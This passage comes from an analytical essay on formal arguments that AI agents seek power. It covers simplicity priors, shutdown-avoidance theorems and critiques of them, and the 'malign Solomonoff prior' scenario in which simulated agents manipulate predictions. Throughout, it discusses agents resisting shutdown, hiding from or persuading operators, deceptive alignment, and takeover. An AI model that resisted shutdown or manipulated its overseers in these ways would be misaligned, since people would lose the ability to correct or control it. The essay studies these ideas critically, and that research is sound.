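So the network with the smallest weights is nearly as compressed as the shortest program. But the result is too coarse to compare a goal with its swapped version. For a function of a million bits, the formula gives about 50,000 units of weight, and a 20-bit instruction adds about one. The theorem shows only that the ratio between the formula and the true minimum approaches 1, so the formula could be off by hundreds of units at that size.

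Musat also notes that the result covers the network that minimises the weights, not a typical network. Preliminary work suggests that drawing weights from a common distribution, such as a bell curve, doesn't reproduce a simplicity prior over programs.

Training might not find the network that scores best on its objective. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) describes a training objective that explicitly favours short descriptions and tests it on a small task, copying four bits. Weights chosen by hand scored well on the objective, but training from random weights never reached a comparable score.

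The design of a network can also change the direction of the bias. Thomas Fink announces a proof in the London Institute's *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor* (2026) that adding layers makes simple outputs exponentially more probable in one idealised machine. But in Mingard and colleagues' image experiments, adding layers to networks with widely spread starting weights made them do worse on new images, which fits a weaker preference for simplicity.

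### From simple functions to simple goals

A policy is a function from situations to actions, so these results could apply to an agent's policy, but they don't automatically apply to its goal.

In the two-room world, "carry on, then stay in room B" is a very simple policy. It is optimal for the goal that gives 1 to room B and 0 to everything else, but also for a goal made of five patternless numbers if room B's is the highest. A simplicity bias over functions assigns a probability to the policy but doesn't divide that probability among these goals.

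A goal with a short description can also require a complicated function. "Win at chess" is a short goal, and a short program could play perfectly by searching through every possible game, but it would take longer than the age of the universe. Code length doesn't measure this running time. A network has to choose each move after a fixed amount of calculation, so it needs a great deal of chess knowledge in its weights to play well.

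Carlsmith describes an assumption that would close this gap, taken from Hubinger's toy model of a trained system. In that model, the length of the algorithm is the sum of the lengths of the agent's picture of the world, its procedure for choosing actions, and its goal. If the first two lengths are the same for every candidate, a preference for short algorithms becomes a preference for short goals. Carlsmith doubts that a network's goals need be separate from everything else in it. If they are spread across many habits and rules of thumb, there may be no goal whose length you could measure.

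Suppose, then, that we skip goals and apply the random-network prior directly to policies. The last step of such a network multiplies each internal signal by a weight and adds up the results. Let the agent press the off switch if the total is positive. If you reverse the sign of every weight in this last step, a network that presses the switch becomes one that doesn't, and vice versa. When positive and negative weights are equally likely, the two networks are equally probable, so the odds of pressing the switch are exactly even. (Mingard and colleagues don't discuss agents, but this follows from drawing the weights symmetrically around zero.)

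The odds remain equal even if there are a million rooms beyond the hallway. Extra options affect the odds only if the agent chooses by comparing outcomes, and a bias towards simple functions doesn't imply that the agent chooses this way.

Training can break the symmetry in either direction. If the agent pressed the left button in every training situation, the simplest function that fits is one that always presses left. Whether the agent then shuts down depends on which button the engineers connected to the switch.

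### Turner's change of mind

Turner's 2021 work treated the reward function as a specification of the agent's goal. Turner's 2022 dissertation still based its strong conclusion about agents resisting correction on that work, but Turner argued in an essay the same year that a trained agent doesn't try to obtain reward.

The argument is easiest to follow in the arithmetic of training. In a common form of reinforcement learning, an agent takes action a in state s, receives a reward, and the training program updates the network:

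change in weights = learning rate × reward × ∇ log π(a|s).

Here π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s, and the last factor gives the direction of weight change that makes the action more likely. Suppose an agent presses each of two buttons with probability 50%, and a single weight sets the odds between them. If it presses the left button and gets a reward of 3, an update with a learning rate of 0.1 raises the probability of pressing left to 53.7%. A reward of 1 would have raised it to 51.2%.

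The reward determines the size of the step. The calculation doesn't write the number 3 into the network or give the network a reason to pursue such numbers. After many updates, the agent has the tendencies those steps produced, and it might pursue coins, reward, or nothing that counts as a goal.

This argument about reward is a serious problem for reading Turner's theorem as a warning about badly written reward functions, because that reading assumes that a designer's mistake in the reward function carries over directly into the agent's goal. But the argument doesn't show that trained agents have no goals, or that the goals they acquire are harmless. The theorem would still be relevant if those goals were distributed like draws from a simplicity prior, and the argument doesn't bear on whether they are.

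In May 2023, Turner added a note describing the related theory as correct but practically irrelevant to alignment. In 2024, Turner withdrew endorsement of the 2021 post that contains the simplicity bound. Turner stood by its technical explanations but thought its speculation seemed wrong, and gave as an example its suggestion that deceptive alignment is prevalent. (Deceptive alignment means that an agent only pretends to share its designers' goals, as Carlsmith's schemers do.)

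### Training as a retargetable process

The n-to-one majorities that Turner and Tadepalli proved require only a decision rule whose choice moves to the larger set of outcomes when you permute its settings, not an agent that maximises its reward. The settings can be the agent's own utility function or a reward function that engineers feed into a training process. In the second case, the training process has to be retargetable in this way, and the trained agent needn't represent the reward.

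They apply their result to the first move in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player can go down, up, left or right, or jump. An agent that picks the first move with the highest immediate reward favours the other four moves over going down by at least four to one, because you can swap the reward for going down with the reward for any other move.

As with the earlier theorems, the majority is a count of settings, some of which may be far more probable than others. One of their toy decision-makers has a single setting, a whole number from 1 to 6. It steers Pac-Man into the ghost if the number is 1 and away from it otherwise, so Pac-Man survives under five of the six settings. But if shorter Elias gamma codes get more weight, the number 1 has a weight of 1/2 and the other five numbers have a combined weight of 11/32, so Pac-Man dies with probability about 59%.

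Whether a real training process is retargetable is an empirical question. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, rewards are so rare that a weak learner may never reach the treasure, in which case swapping the treasure's reward with another may not change what it learns. Turner and Tadepalli expect more powerful training methods to be more retargetable, which is plausible, but they only speculate that such methods will produce agents that take power from people.

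A commenter found a further oddity in these majorities, which is that they can go round in a circle. Suppose a decision-maker has three settings and scores three outcomes like this:

| Outcome | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Y | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Z | 2 | 3 | 1 |

X beats Y under two of the three settings, Y beats Z under two, and Z beats X under two. So even if most settings favour X over Y and most favour Y over Z, it doesn't follow that most favour X over Z. The commenter suggested a stricter definition that rules out such cycles, and suspected that the main results on power-seeking already satisfy it.

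### Goals compatible with training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023) make the most direct attempt to connect these theorems with trained agents, in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They assume that training gives the agent a goal, represented by a reward function that may differ from the one the engineers used. Their training-compatible goals correspond to the set F of goals that fit the training behaviour, but the paper uses a uniform distribution over this set instead of a simplicity prior.

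The trained agent then enters a new state, where one action shuts it down and the others lead to places it never saw in training. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of these places leaves the rewards in training unchanged. If the agent can return to n of these places often enough, the n-to-one theorem applies, and the agent avoids shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals. This bound is two thirds for n = 2 and about 91% for n = 10.

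"Often enough" means that the agent's discounted number of visits is more than 1. Krakovna and Kramar count the reward for shutdown only once, whereas Turner and colleagues let the agent collect it forever. For example, in the two-room world with γ = 0.9, an agent that crosses the hallway and stays in a room has a discounted visit count of 9. Under the goal that gives 3 to *off*, 1 to each room and 0 to the hallway, carrying on earns 9 and shutting down earns 3. The same goal made shutting down the best choice in Turner and colleagues' model.

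They also assume that no reward is negative, which matters a lot when the shutdown reward is given only once. If every state gives a reward of −1, shutting down yields −1 in total, while crossing the hallway and staying in a room yields −10, so the agent should shut down at once. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an agent whose goal is mainly to avoid negative rewards.

The step that keeps swapped goals compatible with training has another gap. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent can't return from the new situation to its training states, but they don't rule out the agent reaching the new situation from those states. Suppose the agent spends training in a room worth 1 per step, for a total of 10 at γ = 0.9. An unused one-way door leads to the new state, which is worth 0, and from there the agent can shut down for a single reward of 8 or stay forever in room C, which is worth 0. Leaving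 would yield at most 7.2, so staying is best and the goal is compatible with training. If the rewards of shutdown and room C are swapped, leaving yields 72. An agent with the swapped goal would have left during training, so that goal is incompatible with the agent's training behavior. The step is sound if the agent can't reach the new states from its training states.

Krakovna and Kramar list the uniform distribution among the simplifying assumptions they would like to see relaxed, along with finite states and actions, a high discount rate and the assumption that the agent learns a goal. The uniform distribution looks like the hardest to defend. It requires a goal to fit what the agent learned in training, but otherwise makes the goal's rewards in new states independent of that training. Mingard and colleagues' learner, which picks at random among the functions that fit its training data,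 works in the same way, and it did no better than chance on new inputs, while trained networks do much better.

A simplicity prior allows goals to carry over to new situations, but it also brings back ties between options. For example, one simple goal gives a reward of 1 for a coin and 0 for everything else. If the new situation has no coins, shutting down and carrying on both earn 0, and the theorem's result about most reward functions doesn't predict what the agent will do. If one of the rooms has a coin, the agent has a reason to carry on.

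### An agent that ran past the coin

Krakovna and Kramar's own example is a 2022 experiment on learned goals by Langosco and colleagues. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player gets a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

"Reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit the training data perfectly, so the data alone didn't decide between them. Some bias led the agent to keep running to the end in new levels. This behaviour is hard to reconcile with a uniform draw from all compatible reward functions, because an agent with unrelated rewards in each new level would have no reason to run to the end.

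The bias may well be a preference for simplicity, since "keep going right" is a very simple policy. But it could also come from training, where the agent got plenty of practice at running right and the coin gave it no information that its position in the level didn't already give. The experiment also can't show whether the agent had a goal or just a habit of moving right, and it didn't involve shutdown.

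To isolate the effect of simplicity, you would have to change how simple each goal is for the network while keeping the training levels the same. Mingard and colleagues did something similar for functions by changing the spread of the starting weights but not the training data. An equivalent test for goals would train agents with strong and weak simplicity biases on the same CoinRun levels, add an off switch that none of them had seen, and compare how often each group avoids it.

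Testing a language model would require a further control. If the model is instructed to finish a task, shutting down prevents it from following that instruction, so its resistance could come from the instruction rather than from a goal it learned in training. The test would have to give the same model the same off switch both with and without a task to finish.

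## From power-seeking to malign incentives

In 2021, Turner read the lower bound on P(PS) as formal evidence that the simplicity prior "has malign incentives". Incentives are malign if they lead an agent to do harm, but the theorem only compares keeping options open with closing them off, for one choice in one situation.

An unfinished survey of arguments for AI catastrophe uses a stricter test, under which a prior over objectives is malign if deceiving people and causing disaster would be useful for a collection of objectives with a high total probability. The survey lists six arguments that AI systems have such a prior, including that harmful objectives may be simple and that they are numerous. Its writer considered none of them conclusive. Turner's bound is closest to the argument from simplicity, since it limits how much longer the programs for PS goals have to be. To pass the survey's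 test, a simplicity prior would have to meet four further conditions:

- PS goals have a substantial probability, not just one above a floor;
- an agent with such a goal would seek power in many situations;
- it would take control from people as well as keeping its own options open;
- its control would do harm.

The bound supplies only the floor, so the first condition depends on further facts about which goals have short programs.

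The second condition is easier to meet if one act of resistance is enough to cause trouble. Suppose an agent faces 100 off switches, and a random goal has a 1% chance of favouring resistance at each one. If these chances were independent, the agent would have a 63% chance of having a reason to resist at least once. But it has the same goal at every switch. If the same goals favour resistance at all 100 switches, the probability stays at 1%. A simplicity prior probably makes this kind of overlap common, because a program that treats all the switches alike is shorter than one that lists 100 separate preferences.

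### From staying on to taking over

Money would help most people with most of their goals, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. Thorstad uses a similar example to separate three claims: that power would help with many goals, that agents with those goals would therefore pursue it, and that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. An argument for catastrophe needs the third claim, which is much stronger than the other two.

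Thorstad accuses Turner and colleagues of "premise shifting" because their results support a different part of the argument. Resistance to shutdown explains why people can't simply switch off an agent that is already trying to take over, but not why it would try in the first place. Turner and colleagues offer only their conjecture about resources to explain the attempt.

The objection is logically right, but the gap between power-seeking and malign incentives is narrower when people control the switch, because an agent that does better by staying on then has some reason to interfere with them. How far it would go depends on how much better it does, which isn't part of the definition of a PS goal. Suppose that resisting shutdown leaves the agent somewhere worth 0 with probability q, and otherwise in room A, which is worth 1. If *off* is worth 0.99, the agent resists only if q is below 1%.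 If *off* is worth 0, it resists even when it will almost certainly fail. Both goals are PS, and the second is easier to write down.

Turner's swap also preserves the strength of the preference, though neither Turner nor Thorstad points this out. The inequalities in the proof of the bound give

V_open(φR) − V_close(φR) ≥ V_close(R) − V_open(R).

If shutting down is better by m under R, staying on is better by at least m under φR. The total probability of goals that favour staying on by at least m is therefore at least 2^(−c) times that of goals that favour shutdown by at least m. This partly supports the third condition, because an agent with a strong preference would give up a lot to stay on. But it might only need to hide from its operators or persuade them to leave it running.

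Whether control does harm depends partly on whether one agent's power comes at the expense of others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would each accept anyone's choice of toppings. Each friend has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody loses anything. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way. Tarsney leaves open exactly when an agent seeking power for itself would also seek to disempower others.

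### An agent that counts sheep

Thorstad also argues that if the theorems described a real threat, the threat would be easy to remove. We could replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent can go from any state to any other in one step but can never leave. In each state, the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room, so by Proposition 6.9 most goals favour entering it.

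Defenders of the theorems can accept this, in which case designers can deal with the threat by telling their agents about Dreamland. Or defenders can reply that a sophisticated agent would value the sheep-counting states about equally, and so treat Dreamland like a single off state. Thorstad has some sympathy for this reply, but defenders who make it must give up the kind of counting that made shutdown look unattractive.

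A simplicity prior supports the second reply. The following test is not Thorstad's. Take the two-room world, replace *off* with a Dreamland of 1,024 states, and let the agent maximise average reward. A toy language has these programs:

| Program | What the goal rewards | Total weight |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | Every Dreamland state | 1/8 |
| 001, then 10 bits naming a state | One Dreamland state | 1/8 |
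| 01 | Room A | 1/4 |
| 10 | Room B | 1/4 |

Each goal that rewards a single Dreamland state has a weight of 1/8,192, because naming the state takes 10 bits. All 1,024 together have a total weight of 1/8. Entering Dreamland is therefore best with probability 1/3, the same as for a single *off* state with the program 00. If every goal that rewards a single place were equally likely, entering Dreamland would be best with probability 99.8%.

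Goals with no pattern do raise Dreamland's probability slightly. Suppose the unused programs that start with 11 include a 10-bit instruction to copy an arbitrary table of rewards. If ties are rare, about a third of these tables favour a single *off* state over the two rooms, while nearly all favour a Dreamland of 1,024 states. But the tables have a total weight of only 1/1,024, so they raise Dreamland's probability from 33.3% to 33.4%. The effect would be larger in a language with a shorter copy instruction.

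Likewise, dividing room A into 1,024 states would hardly make a simplicity prior favour it more. So the prior avoids Thorstad's objection by removing the advantage that having more options was supposed to provide.

Turner's lower bound still holds, because it depends on the number of bits needed to describe a swap, not on the number of states. But it also applies to Dreamland, because swapping a room's states with matching Dreamland states turns goals that favour the room into goals that favour Dreamland, again adding at most c bits. If the bound is evidence that the simplicity prior produces malign incentives, it is equally good evidence that the prior produces an incentive to favour Dreamland.

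### What swapped goals say about an actual agent

Thorstad's main complaint is that facts about permuted goals are "motivationally inert", since an agent acts on its own goal. The full-size version of the two-room world has eight states, with three in each room, and Thorstad gives one agent these rewards:

| Goal | *off* | Start | Left room | Right room | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own | 3 | 0 | 0, 2, 2 | 0, 1, 1 | Shut down |
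| *off* swapped with a state on the right | 1 | 0 | 0, 2, 2 | 0, 1, 3 | Go right |
| *off* swapped with a state on the left | 2 | 0 | 0, 3, 2 | 0, 1, 1 | Go left |

There are 1,680 ways to arrange these eight rewards. If the agent maximises average reward, shutting down is strictly best in 321 of them, or about 19%. (This count isn't Thorstad's.) The count would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with any of the other arrangements. The agent would then have been lucky to get a goal that favours shutdown, and designers who trained many such agents should expect most of them to resist.

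Thorstad doubts that the agent was lucky, and compares the agent to a person who could either help an old lady across the street or rob her. Thorstad values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100, and doesn't think a different upbringing could easily have swapped those values. If blackmail and murder are added as options, a crime is the best option in 18 of the 24 ways to assign four different values to the four options, but adding them doesn't make Thorstad any more likely to be a criminal.

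A simplicity prior addresses part of this complaint. It assigns a probability to each goal, so we no longer have to assume that all the arrangements are equally likely. It also supports Thorstad's point about blackmail and murder, because the total weight of a goal's permuted versions is bounded, so adding more crimes to the list needn't make a criminal goal more probable.

But the prior doesn't support Thorstad's confidence about the original two outcomes. Swapping 1 and −100 takes a short instruction. If it takes 10 bits, the goal of robbing the old lady has at least 1/1,024 of the weight of the goal of helping her. Upbringing makes the swapped goal implausible for a person, but the prior doesn't account for upbringing unless you restrict it to goals that fit a record of behaviour. Even then, the answer depends on the assumption that agents get their goals from something like this prior.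 Experiments on neural networks provide much better evidence that networks learn functions this way than that they acquire goals this way.

Thorstad expects a superintelligent agent to learn morality well enough to conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. As evidence that language models already understand such things, Thorstad told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model knew what people would object to, but much weaker evidence about what it would do as an agent with that goal. A capable agent can understand people's values without sharing them, which is part of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis.

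### When more power is always better

Tarsney defends a limited version of the claim that agents seek power by default. In the model, an agent makes choices until it reaches one of finitely many final outcomes, and its goal assigns each outcome a value. Each branch of a decision offers a set of lotteries (probability distributions over the outcomes). One branch gives more power than another if it offers all of the other's lotteries and at least one more. Tarsney proves that an agent with a random goal is more likely than not to choose the branch that gives more power, if the agent breaks ties at random.

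A stronger result holds when every lottery on the weaker branch lies in the interior of the stronger branch's set. On the stronger branch, the agent can then match any lottery from the weaker branch or improve on it by shifting a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. It can therefore always do strictly better there, unless its goal values all outcomes equally.

Tarsney points out that the agent might even accept a risk to reach the stronger branch. Suppose the best lottery on the weaker branch is worth 0.5 and the best one on the stronger branch is worth 0.6. If trying for the stronger branch could instead lead to an outcome worth 0, the agent should try as long as the chance of that outcome is below one in six.

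These two results don't use Tarsney's symmetry assumption, so they hold for a simplicity prior as well. (Tarsney doesn't discuss such priors. Formally, a simplicity prior violates another of Tarsney's assumptions because uncomputable goals get no probability, but the proof only needs some probability close to every possible goal.)

For shutdown, Tarsney suggests, as an idealisation, that an agent that survives can bring about whatever would have happened if it had been destroyed, by doing nothing. If that is right, every goal either favours survival or is a tie. There are then no NPS goals, so P(NPS) is zero and Turner's bound is trivial. In the interior case the only ties are constant goals, so if those have a probability of 90%, P(PS) is exactly 10%.

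Turner and colleagues' model gives a different result because *off* is a state with its own reward, which an agent that stays on can't get by sitting still. So it matters a lot whether a goal rewards an idle agent differently from one that is switched off. "Use no electricity" does, because an idle agent still draws power, but "make coffee" doesn't if the agent makes no coffee either way.

In real choices, one option rarely gives an agent everything the other offers plus something extra. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what random agents will choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One branch lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The other branch lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4 and leaves the other nine at 1/12 each.

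An easy-to-please agent values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0, so it gets 1 from the first branch and about 0.92 from the second. A hard-to-please agent values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0, so it gets about 0.11 from the first branch and 0.25 from the second. Which branch gives more power therefore depends on the agent's goal. Simplicity is of limited help here, because a short instruction to swap the 0s and 1s turns either kind of goal into the other.

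The ranking problem matters less if an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which would let it bring about almost any outcome it liked. An agent with nearly any goal would have reason to seek such power, unless the alternative is already very good or the attempt has serious downsides. Tarsney thinks the theory would predict much less in a world with many powerful agents, where seeking power is risky and rules out other things, such as a quiet life.

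Thorstad reports that the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who asks what agents would do if their desires were chosen at random, also finds that they may favour keeping their options open. But disempowering people can close off options, since it leaves fewer agents to interact with, and an agent that tends to keep its options open need not tend to make them as secure as possible. Gallow doesn't count power-seeking among the things that most agents would want. If power is defined as the ability to get what you want without giving anything up, it is useful by definition, but Gallow thinks this makes the claim uninteresting. Tarsney's definition isn't open to quite the same objection, because it doesn't depend on the agent's desires. However, it leaves out what an agent must give up to gain power, which often determines whether power is worth seeking.

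### Agents inside a prediction

A "malign prior" can also be something quite different, a prior over predictions that contains agents trying to manipulate whoever uses it. In Solomonoff induction, the ideal method of prediction that AIXI relies on, you consider every program that prints your observations so far, weight each one by 2^(−length), and see what they print next. In 2016, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that some of the programs with the most weight might contain such agents. Xu (2020) sets out the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*:

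1. A short program can simulate a whole universe. One candidate is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. Xu guesses that about 16 bytes could cover the rules, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and an instruction to read off one cell at regular intervals.
2. A program's running time doesn't affect its weight, so the universe can run for long enough that its inhabitants take over most of it.
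3. The inhabitants realise that their universe is part of the prior. They work out which cells a short program would be likely to read, and take control of those cells.
4. They simulate other universes until they find someone using the prior to make an important decision, and make their cells match that person's observations.
5. When the decision comes, they output whatever prediction will get them the result they want.

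The program we want the prior to favor simulates our own universe and prints what our camera sees. The laws of physics may be short, but the program also has to specify which camera, and that could take many bits. A program that produces the same output by simulating another universe might be shorter. Xu compares this to a programming language in which you have to type every character of code ten times, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write almost any program in that language is to put ordinary code in quotation marks and add a command to run it.

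The inhabitants can also save bits by being selective. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a universal machine that suits them, and that one decision in a thousand is important. If they ignore all other universes and decisions, they gain a factor of between a billion and a trillion, or 30 to 40 bits. These guesses matter a lot because the argument depends on which of two very long descriptions is shorter.

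Xu argues that a program that predicts well and then turns malign need not be longer than one that just predicts well, because its inhabitants decide for themselves when to lie, so the change needs no extra code. Solomonoff induction makes only a limited number of mistakes, but this doesn't help much. If the malign program is 20 bits shorter than the honest one, it has about a million times the weight until its first wrong prediction rules it out, and that one prediction can do lasting harm if it leads to an irreversible decision.

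Different universes might also push in different directions and cancel each other out. Xu answers that the simplest universe could dominate. If it doesn't, 100 equally influential universes could each push with a probability of 1%, so that usually no more than one or two do.

### Whether the inhabitants could do it

The blogger nostalgebraist (2024) raises a harder problem in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* No program can calculate the universal prior, so the inhabitants of a program can only simulate people who use a practical approximation of it. Such an approximation would give slow programs little weight, since nobody can wait for them to finish, and a program that simulates a whole universe before it prints anything useful is extremely slow. The inhabitants can therefore influence the universal prior, but they can't work out what anyone would do with it,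 and they have little influence over the approximations they can understand.

A commenter replied that manipulation doesn't require a full simulation. An expert on a government panel of ten can guess which signals the government trusts and where the other nine are weak, without simulating the government. If the inhabitants only need this kind of rough knowledge, they may not have to calculate the prior at all.

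nostalgebraist answered that a small departure from an ideal can change everything, as with the thin layer of slow air around an aeroplane wing. The layer takes up almost no space, but a model without it gets the forces on the wing badly wrong. This seems the right standard to apply. Nobody has shown that the argument still works once everyone involved has to use approximations.

Other writers think the details of Solomonoff induction don't matter much. Matolcsi (2024) argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* that a more general story is enough, in which humanity asks an honest superintelligent oracle whether to go to war with an alien civilisation. By any normal calculation war is the better choice, but the oracle starts to wonder whether it is in a simulation, in which case the right prediction depends on whoever is running it. If the problem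 comes from this kind of reasoning about simulations, giving less weight to slow programs won't solve it.

*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) partly accepts the argument. Wyeth used to think that if Solomonoff induction gave the simulators substantial weight, then we should too, and there was no attack to worry about. But Solomonoff induction doesn't assume that it is running on a computer inside the universe it predicts. Its observations could just as well come from the inside of a star, so a program that models the universe directly needs extra bits to specify that they come from a robot or a brain. A program containing simulators who care only about decision-makers can omit most of those bits, because the simulators' interests already narrow down where the observations come from.

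In a reply that Wyeth quotes, Wei Dai adds that one civilisation could run a trillion simulations of our planet, each with about as much weight as the real one. Unlike extra states in Dreamland, extra copies add weight here. A program picks out a planet by its place in the universe, so a civilisation that fills more places with copies gets a larger share of that universe's weight.

Wyeth still doubts that the attack would work. The other universe has to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early, have a great deal of computing power, and contain a civilisation that cares about influencing universes it can never visit. Each important moment that passes without interference is also evidence against the simulators, although Wei Dai suggests they could keep starting new simulations from an untouched copy. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice.

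### Why neither claim implies the other

Turner's claim is about an agent that gets its goal from the prior, while Christiano's is about agents inside the programs that make up the prior. Christiano's argument assumes that some of these agents seek power, since they have to take over their universe. But as Xu notes, this has to happen in only one sufficiently simple universe, so the argument could hold even if most goals favoured shutdown.

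The ten-zero machine built around a single goal g shows that the two questions are separate, because the choice of g can push P(PS) close to 1 or close to 0 without changing how trustworthy the machine's predictions are. (None of these writers makes this argument.) When the machine is used to predict what a camera will see, programs that print g don't match the camera's record, so they drop out. Every remaining program is a program for the ordinary machine U with ten zeros in front. The zeros divide all the weights by 1,024, so the odds between honest and malign programs are the same as on U, whichever goal is chosen for g.

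The two kinds of malign prior can still overlap, because a program could simulate a universe, let its inhabitants choose the rewards, and print the resulting reward function. This overlap hardly matters for small worlds. If "reward only room A" takes 40 bits and the simulated universe takes Xu's figure of 16 bytes (128 bits), the simulation has about 3 × 10^(−27) times the weight of the direct program.

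The comparison could have a different result for a goal that takes a million bits to write down directly. Xu discusses Christiano's suggestion that a desperate humanity could use the universal prior to construct a utility function and let it control the entire future. The inhabitants of other universes would have strong reason to influence that choice, and Xu expects the resulting function would probably represent the values of the inhabitants of one of those universes.
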